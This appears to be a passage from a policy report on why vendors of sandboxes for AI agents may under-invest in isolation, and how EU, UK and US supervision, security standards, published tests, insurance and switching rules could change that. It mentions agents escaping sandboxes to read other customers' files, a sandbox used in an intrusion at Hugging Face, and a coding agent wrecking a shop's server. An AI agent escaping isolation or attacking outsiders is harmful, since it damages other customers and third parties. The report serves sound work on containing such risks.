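The reasons to expect under-investment don't apply equally to every vendor.

| Reason to expect under-investment | Large clouds | Young specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor bears little of the loss | Strong, because caps are low and sandboxes are a small part of the business | Mixed, because caps are low but an escape could ruin the main product |
| Customers can't see the quality | Fairly strong, even for expert customers | Strong, especially for hosted services |
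| The vendor couldn't pay for a large failure | Weak | Strong |
| The vendor relies on others' security work | Weak for software they maintain themselves | Strong, though they still have to install fixes |

A large cloud such as AWS could survive a loss that would bankrupt most specialists, and a serious flaw in Firecracker would threaten AWS's other services as well as its sandboxes. AWS therefore has good reason to spend heavily on the isolation boundary itself. It is more likely to underinvest in features that matter mainly to agents, such as outbound network controls. The open path in AgentCore fits this pattern, because AWS permanently closed it only after BeyondTrust made it public.

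**Young specialists** make many of their basic design choices when they have little money and few customers to lose, so liability and reputation give them little reason to spend on isolation. Once one is worth $1 billion, as Daytona is, an escape could cost it far more than any court would order it to pay. It then has a strong reason to improve its isolation, but changing the basic design may be expensive and could break its customers' work.

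Both kinds of vendor have much less reason to protect third parties than customers. If one customer's agent reads another customer's files, the victim can switch vendors and warn others. If an agent uses a sandbox to attack an outside company, the victim isn't a customer who can leave, and the vendor's other customers may not see the attack as a product failure. The intruders who broke into Hugging Face used a Modal customer's sandbox in July 2026, and Modal raised $750 million three months later.

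## Supervision, standards and insurance for sandbox suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK directly supervise some of the large cloud providers that sell sandboxes, but neither has listed a specialist sandbox vendor. EU cybersecurity law probably covers the larger specialists. Audits, insurance and rules on switching suppliers also influence vendors, mostly through what customers ask for. Published isolation tests would address under-investment most directly, because customers could see the quality of the isolation they were paying for.

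| Instrument | Does it reach a specialist sandbox vendor today? | Cause of under-investment it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervision | Only through the contracts of banks that use it | Hidden quality, because supervisors can inspect |
| EU cybersecurity law for services (NIS2) | Probably, if the vendor is big enough and serves the EU | The vendor's small share of the loss, through fines |
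| EU cybersecurity law for products (Cyber Resilience Act) | Only for software that customers run themselves | Reliance on others' security work |
| Audits and isolation tests | If the vendor volunteers or customers insist | Hidden quality |
| Insurance | If the vendor or its customers buy it | Inability to pay; hidden quality, if premiums reflect it |
| EU switching rules (Data Act) | Yes, if it serves the EU | Weak pressure from competitors |

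### Direct supervision of suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risk. It also lets three EU financial authorities directly supervise a technology supplier if enough of the financial system depends on it. *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published by the securities markets authority, ESMA, names the first 19 suppliers designated for this supervision. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with telecoms operators, consultancies and data companies, but not Modal, Daytona, E2B, Vercel or Cloudflare.

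A lead overseer, one of the three authorities, can demand documents from a listed supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) shows that these recommendations can cover how the supplier installs security fixes and whether its terms create a single point of failure. An inspector could therefore learn how long a supplier takes to update its isolation software, which customers of hosted services rarely know.

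DORA's fines for suppliers are modest. A supplier that refuses to provide information, admit inspectors or report on its follow-up to recommendations can owe up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with $1 billion in annual turnover, that is about $27,000 a day and $5 million in total, or 0.5% of annual turnover. The overseer can't fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a supplier that leaves a serious risk unaddressed, which a vendor with many bank customers would fear much more than the fine.

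### Why the thresholds miss specialists

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the tests for listing a supplier. The supplier must serve at least 10% of the firms in at least one category of financial firm, such as banks, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. Only services that support "critical or important functions" count. Systemically important institutions must also use the supplier, and at least 10% of the firms in a category must have no adequate alternative or find it very difficult to switch suppliers.

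In a hypothetical category of 4,000 banks, a sandbox vendor would need at least 400 as customers for important work. Hosting an agent that tidies a bank's internal code might not count as important work. At least 400 banks would also have to find the vendor hard to replace, which is unlikely in a crowded market.

The last test makes sense for outages, because a bank with an alternative vendor can move its agents there if its current one stops working. But an alternative doesn't help a bank whose files another customer's agent has already copied.

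The tests also assess each supplier separately, so they can miss a component that many suppliers share. Ten vendors could each serve 5% of banks and run the same isolation software without any of them reaching the threshold. To address hidden dependence, the regulation also requires the authorities to assess suppliers' subcontractors. This would cover a cloud provider that hosts the sandboxes, but the maker of a free open-source program usually isn't a subcontractor. Amazon, which created Firecracker, is on the list only because of its cloud business.

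DORA's text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to review these criteria by January 17, 2028, so they may change. AI companies may join the list before then. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in entering the framework. There is no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. If OpenAI were added to it and had completed its purchase of Ona, the overseer might be able to examine Ona's sandboxes where banks relied on them.

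DORA can affect an unlisted vendor through its customers. If a bank uses the vendor for an important function, the contract must let the bank inspect and audit the vendor, and the bank must have a plan for leaving. The most significant financial firms must also test their live systems with simulated attacks at least every three years, and those tests can include a supplier's systems. A bank could therefore have a sandbox's isolation tested this way, though the results would normally stay confidential.

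### The UK's shorter list

The UK's regime for critical third parties began in January 2025, and the Treasury made its first designations in July 2026. It named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). None of the four is a specialist sandbox vendor. The Treasury has told Parliament that it intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

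According to Verdict, the four companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators. UK regulators can also make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers, whereas the EU's overseers mainly issue recommendations.

A place on the list is not a mark of quality. The Treasury says that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, and banks remain responsible for managing the risk.

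Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, thinks the government may eventually need to consider designating specific AI firms. From March 2027, new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers should show regulators which vendors financial firms depend on, making it easier to spot a sandbox vendor that has become important to UK finance.

### Rules written for outages

Both regimes mainly aim to keep financial services running. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that European regulators worry about an outage at a supplier that many banks use. AWS had such an outage in October 2025. An agent that quietly attacks an outside company from a sandbox does not interrupt banking services.

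These regimes also protect only part of the economy. British oversight covers the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, not its other operations. An inspection might lead AWS to improve a product for all its customers, which would help the clinic whose agent uploaded patient records, but no financial regulator is responsible for the clinic's network settings.

Even for outages, the list may leave out some of the suppliers that matter. A-Team Insight points out that recent disruptive incidents came from suppliers outside the 19 designated companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over the listed cloud providers could still be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

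Lower thresholds would cover more vendors, but the industry already thinks the current ones are too low. Linklaters' *Commission finalises approach to criticality criteria and oversight fees* notes that consultation respondents also wanted criteria better suited to a supplier's size, and that the Commission changed little. Their concern is reasonable. A supervised company needs compliance staff, and one from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months. If this cost $3 million a year, it would take 0.3% of revenue from a vendor with annual revenue of $1 billion and 15% from one with $20 million. Some small vendors would leave or sell themselves to larger rivals, so supervision meant to reduce concentration risk could increase it.

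### EU cybersecurity law for services and products

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies whether or not a company serves banks. It covers cloud services, which Springlex's *Article 1 Subject matter* (2024) defines as giving on-demand access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". This describes Modal's product well. A cloud company falls under the directive if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Modal is clearly large enough, and smaller specialists may be too. A vendor that offers services in the EU but has no office there must appoint a representative in the EU.

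These companies must manage their security risks and report significant incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts 13 groups of technical requirements for cloud companies and similar businesses. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For others, it is at least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher. A vendor in the top group with $1 billion in turnover could face a $20 million fine, about four times the most it could owe under DORA's daily penalty. This would give the vendor a direct stake in losses that its contracts make others bear.

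*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents are significant. For a cloud service, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes qualifies, as does a suspected malicious breach of data confidentiality. A vendor would therefore have to report an escape in which one customer's agent read another's files. It is less clear what the vendor would have to report if an agent used a working sandbox to attack a third party, as happened at Hugging Face. NIS2 doesn't specify which outside addresses a sandbox may contact by default.

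The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating defaults. It covers products with digital elements, including software, and requires them to have a secure default configuration from December 2027. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, a new duty discussed in Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). The act applies to vendors that sell software for customers to run on their own machines, but it covers a hosted service only if the service is the remote part of a product, so most rented sandboxes probably fall outside it.

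The act names hypervisors and container software as important products, which generally need an outside assessment before sale. Open-source software that its makers don't sell is mostly exempt, so the act may not apply to Amazon for publishing Firecracker. A company that builds such software into a product it sells must check it carefully and report any flaw it finds to the maintainers. This addresses a vendor's temptation to rely on other people's security work. The act leaves an odd gap, though, because its rule on secure defaults would protect a customer with enough expertise to host its own sandboxes but not a clinic that rents one.

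### What a security certificate shows

Vendors that want to reassure customers usually cite a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant examines whether a company's security controls meet broad criteria. The company describes its own system and chooses many of the controls. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working process for finding and managing security risks. Both help rule out vendors with no process, but neither requires anyone to try to break out of a sandbox.

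The payment card industry's security standard is more specific. It requires companies that host several card-handling customers to simulate attacks at least every six months to test the separation between those customers. A sandbox vendor could accept the same duty, though the card standard doesn't require companies to publish the results.

New standards for agents have a different gap. CoSAI's voluntary framework calls for an audit report and a penetration test summary from platform providers, but doesn't specify what the test should cover. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, includes regular technical testing. But it certifies the agent and not the rented sandbox underneath, so a customer could buy a certified agent and still know very little about its isolation boundary.

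### Why published tests would help

A certificate that nearly every vendor holds can't help a vendor charge more for a better product. In the earlier example, the careful vendor spent $11.5 million a year more on isolation than its rival. Spread over 10,000 customers, that is $1,150 each per year. Many customers would probably pay that for a measurably lower chance of losing their data.

A useful test would give results that differ between vendors. It could report how many days a vendor took to install each important fix, whether independent testers escaped a sandbox, and whether the network rules blocked all the traffic they should. Andronchik and Lokhmakov have measured how quickly some products adopt fixes, but only on an operator's own machine. Testing a hosted service usually requires the vendor's permission, and E2B's standard terms ban such testing.

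Public bug bounties act as continuous security tests. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine that uses KVM, the part of Linux on which Firecracker relies. If skilled people try for years and nobody collects, that is good evidence that KVM, which several vendors use, is secure, but a particular vendor could still have set up its own service insecurely.

Tests can also mislead, because vendors may improve whatever the test measures and neglect the rest, and a result can be out of date after the next software update. Detailed results might help attackers, so a tester should give the vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing. A small vendor may not be able to afford frequent tests, although large customers could share the cost.

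The choice of what to test matters most for third parties, because customers will pay to know whether their own files are safe but have less reason to pay for a test of how easily a sandbox could be used to attack someone else. If the test included default network settings, publishing the results would at least let outsiders and regulators see which vendors leave network access open by default.

### How premiums could reward better isolation

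An insurer has a financial reason to find out which vendors are safe. The customer in the earlier example pays $5,000 a month for sandboxes and would lose $6 million if another customer's agent copied its files. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the insurer would pay out an average of $60,000 a year. Moving to a vendor with half the risk would cut this to $30,000. If the insurer passed on the whole saving, the customer could spend 50% more on sandboxes and be no worse off.

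Insurers have much more reason to study a vendor's isolation when they insure the customer than when they insure the vendor. A vendor's liability insurance pays what the vendor legally owes, which a cap of twelve months' fees might limit to $60,000 for this customer. That gives the vendor's insurer little reason to study the isolation. The customer's own insurer would pay the customer's $6 million loss. It can usually then take over the customer's claim against the vendor, but the same cap limits what it can recover.

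Cyber insurers have changed their clients' behaviour before. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began requiring a second login factor before offering cover. They could also ask whether a company's agents run in a sandbox and whether the sandbox blocks connections to unknown addresses. But they have far fewer past claims involving agents to learn from, so a discount for stronger isolation would at first rest largely on judgement.

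Insurance also helps when a vendor can't pay for the harm it causes. A customer could require its vendor to carry a policy, or a law could require every vendor to have one. The coverage would have to be large enough to matter, and a small vendor that couldn't find an insurer for that amount would have to close.

### When every client claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If an insurer has 100 of these customers, each with a 1% chance of a $6 million loss each year, and the losses are independent, it can expect one loss a year. With $30 million it can pay for five, and there would be more than five in about one year out of 1,900.

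Now suppose all 100 customers depend on the same isolation software, and any loss hits all of them. The average yearly payout is still $6 million, but the insurer needs $600 million available to pay for a single bad year. If having that money ready costs 5% a year, the premiums look like this:

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Money the insurer keeps available | $30 million | $600 million |
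| Expected payout per customer | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of keeping the money available, per customer | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly premium, before other costs | $75,000 | $360,000 |

The second premium is nearly five times as high as the first for the same average loss, and six times what the customer pays for its sandboxes. The reward for better isolation is also proportionally smaller, since a $30,000 discount is 40% of the first premium but only 8% of the second.

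Insurers limit what they would pay for a widespread event. Chubb, a large insurer, sells cyber policies with separate limits for events that hit many clients at once. Many policies exclude failures of basic infrastructure, such as power grids or the internet's core systems. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Some insurers pass part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which repay investors less, or nothing, if a disaster happens.

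Customers can therefore be least protected in a correlated failure. Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

### AI exclusions and new cover for agents

Some insurers want to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property.

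These exclusions could hurt third parties as well as policyholders. If the payroll company's coding agent wrecks a furniture shop's server, the shop may get paid only if the payroll company's insurance covers the damage. An exclusion also gives the payroll company a stronger reason to be careful, at least about losses it could afford to pay.

Other insurers treat AI as a new market. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI failures with insurers at Lloyd's. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its AIUC-1 standard. This is the most promising way to reveal quality that buyers cannot see, because someone who expects to pay for failures has a reason to audit honestly. It would apply to sandbox vendors only if the auditors also examined the sandbox.

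### Switching suppliers

The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud company. It defines cloud services broadly enough to include a hosted sandbox. Suppliers can't require more than two months' notice, and customers can normally complete the move within 30 days. Suppliers can't charge for switching from January 12, 2027. Companies that rent out basic computing power must help customers get comparable results from the next supplier, while others must offer open interfaces.

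The act may change little for sandboxes. Most last minutes or hours and leave few files behind, and developers can already swap vendors with a toolkit. It could do more for specialist vendors, which are customers of the large clouds and may store a lot of data there.

Easier switching between vendors has mixed effects on safety. It helps customers leave a careless vendor after an agent escapes its sandbox, but also lets developers leave a careful vendor because its network rules annoy them.

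Self-hosting makes a customer less dependent on any vendor, but it moves the safety work to the customer's own staff, who may be worse at it. A bank with a security team might do this work well, but a clinic probably wouldn't. For most small customers, opening a second account with a vendor that uses a different isolation method is probably safer than self-hosting.

### US policy in late 2026

The US has no close equivalent of DORA's public list. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The Federal Reserve examined an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019. The law has no size threshold like the EU's 10%, so in principle it could apply to a sandbox vendor with a single bank customer. No examination of a specialist sandbox vendor appears to have been made public.

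Since 2022, these regulators have also required companies that serve banks to notify those banks of security incidents that seriously disrupt the service for four hours or more. This rule is also built around outages, so if an agent copied a bank's files without interrupting the service, the supplier might not have to notify the bank.

US and European banking regulators have begun questioning banks about AI agents, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). A bank that has to explain how it contains its agents will probably ask its sandbox vendor the same questions.

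State laws on advanced AI mostly do not cover sandbox suppliers. California's SB 53, for example, places duties on companies that train the most powerful models, not on vendors that only rent out computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on the security of agents in January 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards the next month. Its standards are normally voluntary, but the government can require vendors to meet them when it buys their services. Federal agencies generally need a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP before they use a cloud service. If that assessment required a published isolation test, vendors that wanted government business would have to take one, and other customers could read the results.
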